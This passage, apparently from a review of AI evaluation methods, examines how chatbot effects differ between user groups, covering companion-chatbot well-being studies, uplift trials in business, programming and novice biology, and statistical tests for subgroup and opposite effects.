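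Self-disclosure did have opposite associations with well-being in the two groups. Each standard deviation of greater willingness to share personal matters was associated with well-being 0.08 higher among other users and 0.30 lower among companionship users. Again, the difference was statistically significant only when users were grouped by their stated main reason for using the chatbot, and the 0.08 was barely significant (p = 0.049). People in distress also have more distressing things to disclose. In the donated chats, 60.8% of the most personal conversations involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. The negative association may therefore reflect what people were going through when they turned to the chatbot.

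The evidence about people with few friends is weaker than some accounts suggest. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that intense use among people with small social networks was correlated with poor well-being, most strongly when they mainly wanted companionship. In the abstract of an earlier version of the study, Zhang and colleagues also said that companionship use was associated with lower well-being, particularly among people without strong human support.

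In their revised analysis, however, they found no evidence that network size changed the association between seeking companionship and well-being. The estimated interaction was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.28. They calculated that the data favoured a model without the interaction by a factor of about 6.6. They also say that any interaction is too small to matter, using 0.10 as the smallest effect of interest. This claim is harder to accept, because the interval includes values well above 0.10, unless the two figures are on different scales.

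They did find a significant interaction between network size and intensity of use, but in the opposite direction to the article's. The table compares users one standard deviation above and below the average on each measure, based on their estimates. Zero is the well-being of a user who is average on both measures.

| Estimated well-being | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Light use | −0.87 | +0.37 |
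| Heavy use | −0.15 | +0.65 |
| Heavy minus light | +0.72 | +0.28 |

Heavy use went with higher well-being in both columns, and the difference was larger for people with small networks. Heavy users with small networks had below-average well-being, which may be what the article means, but light users with small networks had much lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same interaction as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship, but according to the table, people with many friends weren't worse off if they used chatbots heavily. The gap between people with large and small networks was smaller among heavy users (0.80) than among light users (1.24) because the isolated heavy users were better off than the isolated light ones.

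None of this shows that heavy use helps isolated people. The survey recorded use and well-being at the same time, and people who feel better may have more energy to spend on chatbots. The intensity scale also includes feelings about chatbots, which cheerful people may rate more highly. In the donated chats, where the researchers measured intensity as the share of companionship conversations, it had no significant association with well-being.

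Self-selection could also explain why people who sought companionship were worse off. People whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller were about 3 percentage points more likely to give companionship as their main reason, a large increase on an overall rate of 11.8%. The sample also left out people who had tried Character.AI and given it up within a month, including any who stopped because it upset them. Zhang and colleagues say that they can't establish causes. Their study shows associations that differ between groups, mostly in size.

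### Seven kinds of user

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) claim in *Chatbot Companionship* that similar use can lead to markedly different outcomes for different people. They surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. People with longer sessions tended to be slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10), but people who used chatbots more often weren't significantly lonelier.

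Session length no longer significantly predicted loneliness once Liu and colleagues accounted for other factors. Their model explained about half the variation in loneliness, mainly through personality and the size of people's social networks. It also held problematic use constant, such as losing control over how much one uses the chatbot. If long sessions lead to problematic use, which then makes people lonelier, problematic use is a mediator, and holding it constant hides part of the effect. Liu and colleagues did find a small indirect association of this kind, so their finding that use doesn't "directly" predict loneliness is compatible with some harm from use.

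The study found one sign that the association differs between people. Among people who felt more drawn to somebody close to them, longer sessions went with slightly more loneliness. The estimates imply that the association reaches zero for people about 1.1 standard deviations below average on this measure, and that below that point longer sessions go with less loneliness. But the interaction was only just significant (p = 0.049) in an exploratory analysis, so it is weak evidence that the association runs in opposite directions for different people.

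The researchers then used a computer program to sort the participants into seven profiles.

| Profile | Share of users | Chatbot use | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | Average | Low |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | High | Below average |
| Lonely light users | 14.6% | Average | High |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | Average | High |
| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | Average to low | Low |
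| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | Average frequency, short sessions | High |
| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | Minimal | Average |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the contrast between "fulfilled dependent" and "lonely moderate" users. Both groups had high levels of problematic use, but the first was less lonely than average and the second much lonelier. The researchers conclude that intensive use can be harmless or even beneficial for some people. But the fulfilled users may already have been less lonely and had better social lives before they started using the app. They also had significantly longer sessions, so the two groups' use wasn't quite alike.

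The profiles are also limited evidence of chatbots' effects because the program sorted people by loneliness as well as by chatbot use and other characteristics. It could therefore produce lonely and less lonely groups even if chatbots affected nobody. A similar problem arose when Bissoto and colleagues used a model's predictions to sort X-rays into groups and then compared the model's accuracy across those groups. The seven profiles also overlap heavily, with an average score of −0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the groups are clearly separate.

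The study was retitled *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (2025) when it appeared in conference proceedings, but its survey took place at one point in time, so it measured associations rather than effects. Its profiles may help researchers decide whom to recruit for a trial, but they don't show that a chatbot helped one group or harmed another.

### Scoring the same answer for different users

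Evaluators can avoid self-selection by holding the chatbot's answer fixed and changing only the person who receives it. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues did this with advice on health and personal finance in *Safe for Whom?* (2025). They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions based on Reddit posts. The questions contained no details about the person asking.

To supply those details, people who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as heavy debts, a chronic illness and little social support. Another AI model, o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a client's profile.

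| Information given to the judge | Health advice | Financial advice |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 5 | 5 |
| Low-vulnerability profile | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium-vulnerability profile | About 4 | About 5 |
| High-vulnerability profile | 3 | 3 |

A typical answer was therefore "safe" for a generic user and "somewhat unsafe" for a highly vulnerable one. The wording was identical, so the difference could not have come from the user's choice of chatbot or the way they asked.

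The generic score could be accurate as an average. Suppose, with invented shares, that 70% of the people who ask for health advice have low vulnerability, 20% medium and 10% high. If we take 5.5 as the score for the first group, the average is 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.95, almost exactly the generic score. A service aimed at people in trouble might instead have shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, which would give an average of 3.8. A company that knew only the generic score would overestimate that service's safety by more than a point.

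These scores show differences in judged risk, but they don't show that the advice harms vulnerable people and helps others. To show that, evaluators would need to know what would have happened without the chatbot. A vulnerable person might otherwise have followed worse advice from a stranger online, or received good advice from a doctor. The chatbot's advice could score 3 whether it made that person's situation better or worse.

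The judge's scores may also not track real danger. An AI model given a client's debts and illness may lower its score simply because the profile sounds worrying. Kempermann and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by checking its reasoning on examples, but they didn't formally compare its scores with those of human experts. They treat the consistent pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the judge is reliable, but the same judge produced all the scores, so a consistent bias would produce the same pattern. They acknowledge that the exact numbers depend on the judge and its instructions, and claim confidence only in the direction of the difference.

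In real conversations, people often mention their circumstances, so the chatbot can adapt its answer. Kempermann and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which they added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They used either the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice or those that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. Even the facts that professionals ranked highest didn't fully close the gap between the generic scores and the scores that took the client's profile into account. A test with realistic questions can therefore still miss part of the risk to vulnerable users unless the judge knows who is asking.

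## How the effect of AI help depends on the user's skill

Users differ in skill as well as vulnerability, so an answer that helps an expert may be useless to a beginner. Uplift is how much AI help changes what people can do, compared with a stated alternative such as a search engine. An AI model has no single uplift, because uplift depends on who gets the help, what they are trying to do and what they would otherwise have used.

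AI companies worry most about AI helping people who want to build weapons or attack computer systems. Researchers can't ethically test this directly, so they study harmless substitute tasks or ordinary work, giving AI to some people but not others and comparing the results.

### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, ran a randomised trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Of these, 322 could ask a GPT-4 assistant questions over WhatsApp. The other 318 got links to business training guides, which only one person mentioned when describing later changes to their business. Over the next two months, the researchers asked the owners about their revenue and profits four times and combined the answers into one index.

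They had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses had performed above the median before the trial with those whose businesses had performed below it. The table shows the results from the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, and its appendix. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true effect or difference were zero.

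| Owners | Effect of the assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Not detectable | 0.32 |
| Weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | Below 0.005 |
| Stronger half | Over 15% better | 0.07 |
| Difference between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 |

An evaluator who looked only at the average would have missed the harm to the weaker half.

The loss among weaker owners is well supported, but the gain among stronger ones is less certain. In the 2024 version, Otis and colleagues estimated an effect of −0.09 standard deviations for the weaker half and +0.19 for the stronger half. The halves are the same size, so the average is +0.05, which matches the estimate for the whole sample. If the stronger half had gained nothing, the average would have been about −0.05, which is still inside the 95% confidence interval for the whole sample (−0.06 to 0.16).

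A second analysis gives better evidence that the assistant helped some people. The researchers used machine learning to rank owners by how much they were likely to benefit. The average effect was −0.27 standard deviations in the lower half and +0.35 in the upper half, and neither confidence interval included zero. Owners who had been doing well before the trial were much more common in the upper half.

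Whether the effect differed between groups also depended on how the owners were grouped. Otis and colleagues found no clear difference when they split the owners by sex or by how often they had used ChatGPT.

Weaker and stronger owners asked the assistant similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points among weaker owners but didn't raise it among stronger owners. Stronger owners who had the assistant were more likely to describe specific changes, such as a new way to get electricity during blackouts. The researchers looked for this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

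Other studies have found the opposite pattern. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a study of 5,172 customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced workers gained the most, while the most experienced sometimes did slightly worse work. In a trial of a programming assistant, people using it finished a standard task 56% faster, and again the less experienced gained more.

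Otis and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the task. An assistant that drafts replies to customers makes mostly useful suggestions, so a beginner can simply accept them. A business owner gets about two dozen suggestions of mixed quality and has to choose among them, which takes judgement that weaker owners may lack. This is plausible, but earlier profits reflect more than skill. The stronger owners may also have had more money to spend on good ideas, or customers who were less sensitive to price.

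### Experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, studied only experts. They recruited 16 programmers, who listed 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers chose at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI.

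The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to cut the time they needed by 24%, and even after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%.

This result and the 56% gain in the other programming trial don't establish that AI helps beginners and slows experts down, because the tasks also differed. In the other trial, everyone wrote the same simple web server from scratch, whereas METR's programmers worked on projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. To separate the effect of skill from that of the task, researchers would have to give beginners and experts the same tasks, and few beginners could do much with a project of that size.

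METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). The change from 19% slower in the first trial to 18% faster may not be due only to better tools, because the people and tasks also changed.

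More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden.

If programmers keep the tasks on which AI helps most out of a study, the study will understate the average time saved. Suppose AI cuts completion time by 5% on 70 tasks and by 50% on another 30, and all 100 take equally long without it. The average saving is 18.5%. If programmers hold back 20 of the 30, the average saving on the remaining 80 is about 10.6%, and randomly assigning those 80 to be done with or without AI can't correct this.

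METR therefore thinks its new figures probably understate how much AI helps these programmers. It also thinks AI sped them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the trial very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI, but they measure what people believe. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work was, the same people gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

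Gains claimed inside AI companies can be much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation from November 2026, in which Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because employees had given them little thought. For the company as a whole, METR estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025.

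### Novices in a biology laboratory

Trials about misuse have to use harmless tasks that need skills similar to those needed for the harmful ones. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that stand in for producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught the participants the procedures, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

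| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed one of the more basic tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Modelled success on a "typical" task | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row is the result the researchers chose in advance as the main one. It shows no significant difference, but nine successes in total are too few to rule out that AI cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. For the last row, the researchers combined data from all five tasks in a statistical model after seeing how few people had finished. The model gives a modest benefit a probability of about 86%. The figure of 1.42 applies to a single task, not to completing the whole sequence.

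People with AI also got further before they failed. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This could matter if someone had more than eight weeks. It could also mean that AI helps novices begin a task but not finish it.

Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group completed the more basic task, compared with 62.5% of the other group, a statistically significant difference. But AI may have affected who kept attending, which would make the two groups less alike.

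Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that AI's effect on the more basic task depended on participants' reasoning ability, experience in biology or experience with AI. But the trial was too small to rule out important differences. If the researchers had split participants into two equal groups, the margin of error on the difference in AI's effect between them would have been about 30 percentage points, more than twice the average effect of 13.5 points on that task.

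Over the eight weeks, participants who had AI came to think it had helped them less, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial leaves several populations untested. Most participants (81%) were undergraduates, and 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience in biology. The results therefore can't show what AI does for trained biologists, or for a team that includes one. The participants worked alone, so the trial also can't show whether AI helps a group of novices who divide the work. They also didn't want to cause harm, and somebody who did might persist longer than a volunteer. Newer models may also help more than those of mid-2025.

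The studies of ordinary work don't show how much AI would help experts in biology. If biology is like customer support, experts will gain little because they already know most of what the AI can tell them. If it's more like running a business, they may gain the most because they can recognise the AI's mistakes.

A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), also tested beginners. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory had to carry out a common, harmless procedure that takes three days. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT.

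On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. The paper reports a final total of three out of five for the group without it, but it also reports that one person in that group succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two.

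Experts also helped participants who were stuck, so the study didn't strictly compare ChatGPT with the internet alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues describe it as a pilot and say it was too small for statistically significant results. They concluded that their procedure was too easy, because AI can't help much when people can succeed without it. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because few people in either group completed the core tasks.

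### Whose uplift counts

AI companies set capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Some of these thresholds specify the type of person the AI would help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) quotes commitments from several companies. OpenAI's commitment covers help for novices who want to create biological threats, and Anthropic's covers significant help for individuals who want to deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The words quoted from Google refer to "high impact cyber attacks" without specifying who would carry them out.

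A class of actor is a reference class, so a trial provides direct evidence only about thresholds defined for the kind of people it recruited. The results from Hong and colleagues are evidence about whether AI helps novices, but much weaker evidence about whether it helps "individuals", who could include a professional biologist working alone.

Even the term "novice" needs a definition. Half of the participants in that trial came from biological science or related fields. People who work at a national laboratory may also be better at following technical instructions than most of the public, even if they have never done an experiment. A company that reports no significant uplift for novices should therefore say what its novices had studied.

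Measured uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful uplift as the advantage that a model gives over the documents, search engines and ordinary software that people already have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, 8% with last year's AI model and 9% with this year's. The new model's uplift is 4 percentage points compared with the internet and 1 point compared with the old model. If the old model remains available, the 1-point figure is the right estimate of what the new release adds. But a company that always compares each model with the one before could release ten models in a row that each add 1 point, and never report an uplift above 1 point.

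### Ratios and differences

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a standard measure, the uplift ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A ratio of 1 means AI makes no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people perform five times as well with it. The ratio has no units, so evaluators can use it to compare tasks scored in different ways. If nobody can do a task without AI but somebody can with it, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has given people a new capability, which calls for the closest scrutiny.

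In a small trial, the ratio may be infinite by chance. If none of 76 people succeed without AI, their true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. A single success in the AI group, which could easily be luck, would make the ratio infinite.

The ratio and the difference can rank two groups differently, as with memory's effects on isolated and other users. The next example uses invented numbers.

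| Invented example 4 | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| Experts | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 |

AI raises the success rate from 1% to 5% for novices and from 40% to 60% for experts. Novices have the larger ratio of success rates with and without AI, but experts gain five times as many percentage points. Which group has the larger relative change can also depend on whether an evaluator counts successes or failures. AI reduces the failure rate by about 4% for novices (from 99% to 95%) and by a third for experts (from 60% to 40%), so experts benefit more on this measure.

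A group's success rate without AI also limits its uplift ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that studies should be large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. A fivefold increase in completing the core tasks is unlikely for the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues, since the interval ends at 2.62. It is impossible for the experts in the invented example, who already succeed 40% of the time, because their ratio would be only 2.5 if they all succeeded with AI. A company that acted only on a ratio of 5 or more would therefore never act on results from a group that already succeeds more than 20% of the time.

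The number of attempts can also change the ranking. Suppose everyone in the invented example can try ten times, and each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier results. AI then raises the share of novices who succeed at least once from about 10% to 40%, a gain of 30 points. Experts gain less than 1 point, because nearly all of them succeed at least once without AI. The ten-attempt comparison is more realistic if failed attempts use few resources and nobody notices them, but the single-attempt figures are more relevant if the first failure would get someone caught.

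### How many people would try

Success rates alone don't show how much harm AI would add, because harm also depends on how many people in each group try. If AI doesn't change who tries, the expected number of extra successes in a group is

extra successes = number who try × gain in the success rate

The table applies this to the single-attempt figures in the invented example, for two populations.

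| Novices who try | Experts who try | Extra successes by novices | Extra successes by experts | Pooled uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 20 | 1.6 |

Novices account for nearly all the extra successes in the first population, while experts account for most of them in the second. The two groups contribute equally when there are five novices to every expert, because an expert's gain is five times a novice's. The pooled ratio also depends on the mix of novices and experts.

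Some successes cause more harm than others. If a successful expert caused 20 times as much harm as a successful novice, the ten experts in the first population would add as much expected harm as the thousand novices.

AI may also change who tries. Without AI, 10 of the 1,000 novices would succeed. If AI made the task look easier and 2,000 novices tried instead, 100 would succeed, an increase of 90 rather than 40. An uplift trial can't measure this part of the effect, because the researchers recruit the participants and set them the task.

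## When a difference between groups should change a decision

Suppose a company runs a small randomised trial of the memory feature from the first invented example, with 2,000 users in each arm. Among the 400 isolated users in each arm, 16 come to harm without memory and 24 with it. Among the 1,600 others, 16 come to harm without memory and 8 with it. Each arm has 32 harms in total, so the pooled result shows no effect. The company has to decide whether to treat the two groups differently, even though a difference of eight people in each group could easily be due to chance.

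### The case for trusting the pooled result

The pooled result uses every participant, so chance affects it less than it affects the result for any one group. Suppose a feature lowers harm by the same amount in ten equally large groups, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect (80% power). The feature then has about a 19% chance of appearing to raise harm in any given group, and about an 88% chance of appearing to do so in at least one of the ten.

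Medical researchers have long faced this problem. *Analysis and interpretation of treatment effects in subgroups of patients* (1991) distinguishes differences in degree, where a treatment helps some patients more than others, from differences in kind, where it helps some and harms others. The article advises doctors to disbelieve most apparent differences in kind, because later research has usually not replicated them consistently. It recommends the overall result as a better guide than a group's own result to whether the treatment helps or harms that group.

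Researchers also often claim group differences on weak evidence. *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* reviews 207 trials that reported subgroup analyses. In 64 of them, the researchers claimed that the effect on the trial's main outcome differed between groups. The test for that difference was statistically significant in only 6 of the 64, and the researchers had correctly predicted its direction in only 4.

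*Evaluation of reported claims of sex-based differences in treatment effects across meta-analyses* found 115 claims that a treatment works differently in men and women. Of these, 27 had statistical support and 39 didn't. For the other 49, the data needed to check them weren't available. None of the 27 supported claims had led UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, to recommend different treatment for men and women.

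In *A Consumer's Guide to Subgroup Analyses*, Oxman and Guyatt advise doctors on when to act on reported differences between groups. A difference is more credible if it is large, statistically significant and consistent, if the researchers proposed it before the analysis, and if they tested few others.

The medical evidence supports scepticism, but it doesn't show how often findings of opposite effects are confirmed. The two surveys cover group differences of every kind, and the 1991 article gives a general judgement. Researchers seldom run new trials to check subgroup findings, so many have been neither confirmed nor refuted.

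### The case for splitting

Dismissing opposite effects is a serious mistake when they are real. If the company releases memory to a million users, 20% of them isolated, and the true rates are those in the first example, 4,000 more isolated users and 4,000 fewer of the others will come to harm. Because these changes cancel out, pooled data would not reveal them, however much the company collected.

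Trials in several fields also give some reason to expect groups to respond differently to AI. Lobentanzer concludes from them that average figures misrepresent the benefit to any specific user, team or organisation. AI tools that write up medical appointments mainly saved time for doctors who had been slow at paperwork. Those doctors differed from others only in how much they benefited, but the business assistant in Kenya appeared to help stronger owners and harm weaker ones.

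The medical rules also assume that the treatment has an overall benefit. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* sets three conditions for including a subgroup finding in the guidelines doctors follow. The treatment must have shown a meaningful benefit in the trial as a whole, the grouping factor must have been fixed before random assignment, and a test must show a meaningful difference between the groups' effects. The memory feature would fail the first condition in a trial of any size, because its average effect is zero.

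That condition makes sense for drugs. It stops a manufacturer from rescuing a failed drug by searching for a group that happened to do well, and a drug with no average benefit normally stays off the market anyway. But a company may release a chatbot feature because users like it, even if it has no average effect on harm. Applying the same condition to that feature would leave isolated users exposed to harm.

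Drug regulators sometimes make exceptions. At the *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, a panellist said that a convincing subgroup result might still matter after a trial had failed overall, if patients urgently needed a treatment. The panellist called this the most complicated situation and advised extra care.

### Testing whether the effect differs

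A common mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that the groups differ because only one result is statistically significant. Suppose a feature adds 10 harms per 1,000 in one group, with a standard error of 4, and 8 per 1,000 in another, with a standard error of 5. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two differ by just 2 harms per 1,000. Of the 39 unsupported claims about men and women, 29 were based on this mistake. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns that trials usually have little power within subgroups, so a non-significant result in one group doesn't show that the treatment makes no difference there.

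A test of interaction compares the two effects directly. With d₁ and d₂ as the estimated effects and SE₁ and SE₂ as their standard errors, the evaluator calculates

z = (d₁ − d₂) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If the true effects are equal, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time. In the company's small trial, the effects are +20 and −5 per 1,000, with standard errors of about 15.4 and 3.0. The difference is 25 and its standard error is 15.7, so z is 1.59 and the p-value is 0.11.

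*Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* advises using the overall result to guide decisions about individuals when an interaction test isn't significant. But if the true rates are those in the first example, a trial of this size has only a 36% chance of a significant interaction test, so the company would usually overlook a real difference if it followed this advice. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* uses a looser threshold, treating a p-value between 0.05 and 0.15 as plausible evidence of a difference.

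Interaction tests often need very large trials. Suppose each arm has N people, half of them in each group, and results vary equally in both groups. If the variance of the overall effect is V/N, each group's effect has a variance of 2V/N, because it comes from half as many people. The variance of the difference between the two effects is the sum of their variances, 4V/N. The standard error of the difference is therefore twice that of the overall effect, so a trial needs four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as it would have estimated the overall effect.

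A trial with 80% power to detect an average effect of 10 per 1,000 has only 29% power to detect a difference of 10 per 1,000 between the effects in two equal-sized groups, such as 15 in one and 5 in the other. To detect a difference of 5 with 80% power, the trial would need to be 16 times as large.

When the effects in two equal groups have opposite signs, the difference between them is more than twice the overall effect, so it is at least as easy to detect as the overall effect. It is harder to show that the smaller of the two effects has the opposite sign and isn't zero.

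### Gail and Simon's test

The statisticians Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon (1985) developed a test for this. An evaluator carries it out in three steps:

1. Divide each group's estimated effect by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add up the squares for the groups with positive effects, and separately for those with negative effects.
3. Compare the smaller total with a critical value that depends on the number of groups.

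*The FREQ Procedure*, part of the manual for the statistics program SAS, gives the formula for the p-value. For two groups, it is half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds the smaller total. The smaller total must therefore exceed about 2.71 for the result to be significant at the 5% level. The square root of 2.71 is about 1.645, so both effects must be more than 1.645 standard errors from zero, in opposite directions.

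The limit is 1.645 rather than the usual 1.96 because a false alarm is most likely when the true effect is large in one group and exactly zero in the other. The first group will then almost certainly pass the limit, so a false alarm depends on the second group passing it in the opposite direction, which happens 5% of the time. If both true effects are zero, the false alarm rate is about 0.5%.

With two groups, the p-value from Gail and Simon's test is half the larger of the groups' separate p-values. In the Kenyan trial, these were below 0.005 for the weaker owners and 0.07 for the stronger ones, so the test gives about 0.035. That is moderate evidence that the effects went in opposite directions, and it's more convincing because the researchers had planned the split beforehand.

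*Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) takes an example with four groups from Gail and Simon's paper and gives the effect of treatment on the share of patients who were free of disease after three years.

| Group | Effect in percentage points | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +16.3 | 7.9 | +2.07 | 4.28 |
| 2 | −11.4 | 6.9 | −1.65 | 2.74 |
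| 3 | −4.7 | 6.1 | −0.77 | 0.59 |
| 4 | −15.1 | 5.5 | −2.76 | 7.62 |

The positive total is 4.28 and the negative total is 10.94. The smaller total is below the critical value of about 5.43 for four groups, and the p-value is about 0.09. With relative hazards, which compare how quickly patients on each treatment stopped being free of disease, the smaller total rises to 6.52 and the p-value falls to about 0.03. Each of the four effects has the same sign on both measures, but the evidence for opposite effects is significant only with relative hazards.

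Gail and Simon's test often misses opposite effects. Boos and colleagues imagine a trial in ten equally large medical centres, with 80% power to detect the average effect. In eight centres the treatment has one and a half times the average effect, and in the other two it does as much harm as the average benefit. They prove that the test has at most a 35% chance of detecting the opposite effects. If only one centre has a harmful effect of that size, the limit is 22%.

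In one of their simulated situations, researchers would detect the average effect in 94% of trials and some difference between groups in 77%, but opposite effects in only 4%. Boos and colleagues worry that researchers will then dismiss the variation as unimportant. In *A comparison of the power of two tests for qualitative interactions*, Piantadosi and Gail (1993) propose a range test that uses only the largest and smallest ratios of effect to standard error. It detected the opposite effects in 8% of the same simulations. With two groups, the two tests are identical.

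Boos and colleagues suggest measuring how much effects vary between groups relative to the average effect. They acknowledge that this ratio is hard to estimate when the average is close to zero, but say there is then no strong need to assess the variation. Like the rule for medical guidelines, this is reasonable for a drug that nobody will prescribe, but not for an AI feature that a company may release anyway.

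### How many users the memory trial would need

To detect a harm rate of 60 per 1,000 against 40, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, the standard formula for the number of people per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ 0.02²

The first bracket comes from the significance level and the power, the second adds the variances of the two yes-or-no outcomes, and the divisor is the square of the difference in rates. If the first bracket isn't rounded, the formula gives about 1,860 isolated users per arm. The trial therefore needs about 9,300 users per arm if isolated users make up 20% of participants, and about 37,200 if they make up 5%.

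| What the company wants to detect | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|
| Harm to isolated users (40 against 60) | 9,300 |
| Protection of the others (10 against 5) | 5,800 |
| A difference between the two effects | 6,200 |
| Opposite effects, by Gail and Simon's test | 8,200 |

The interaction test needs fewer users than the test for harm to isolated users because the difference between the effects (25 per 1,000) is larger than either effect. The company could also oversample isolated users. With 6,530 users in each arm (1,860 isolated and 4,670 others), it would have 80% power to detect the effect in each group. It could then weight the two effects by each group's share of the deployment population.

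### Many comparisons and small groups

These sample sizes assume that the company chose isolation as the grouping factor before seeing the results. If it makes 20 independent comparisons in which no difference exists, it has a 64% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons a p-value has to be below 0.0025.

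The correction makes real effects harder to detect. For the comparison among isolated users, the trial would need about 17,700 users per arm instead of 9,300. An evaluator with good reason to suspect that the effect differs in one group therefore does better to name that group in advance than to test many groups.

Another approach is to pull each group's estimate towards the average, with a stronger pull for groups with less data. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In a simple version, the evaluator assumes that true group effects vary around the average with a standard deviation of τ (tau). Each group then keeps this fraction of its distance from the average:

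fraction kept = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

Suppose τ is 10 per 1,000 and the average effect is known to be zero. In the small trial, the estimate for isolated users shrinks from +20 to about +6 because its standard error is large. The estimate for the others shrinks from −5 to −4.6. If a trial with 9,300 users per arm found the same effects, the estimate for isolated users would shrink only to about +13.

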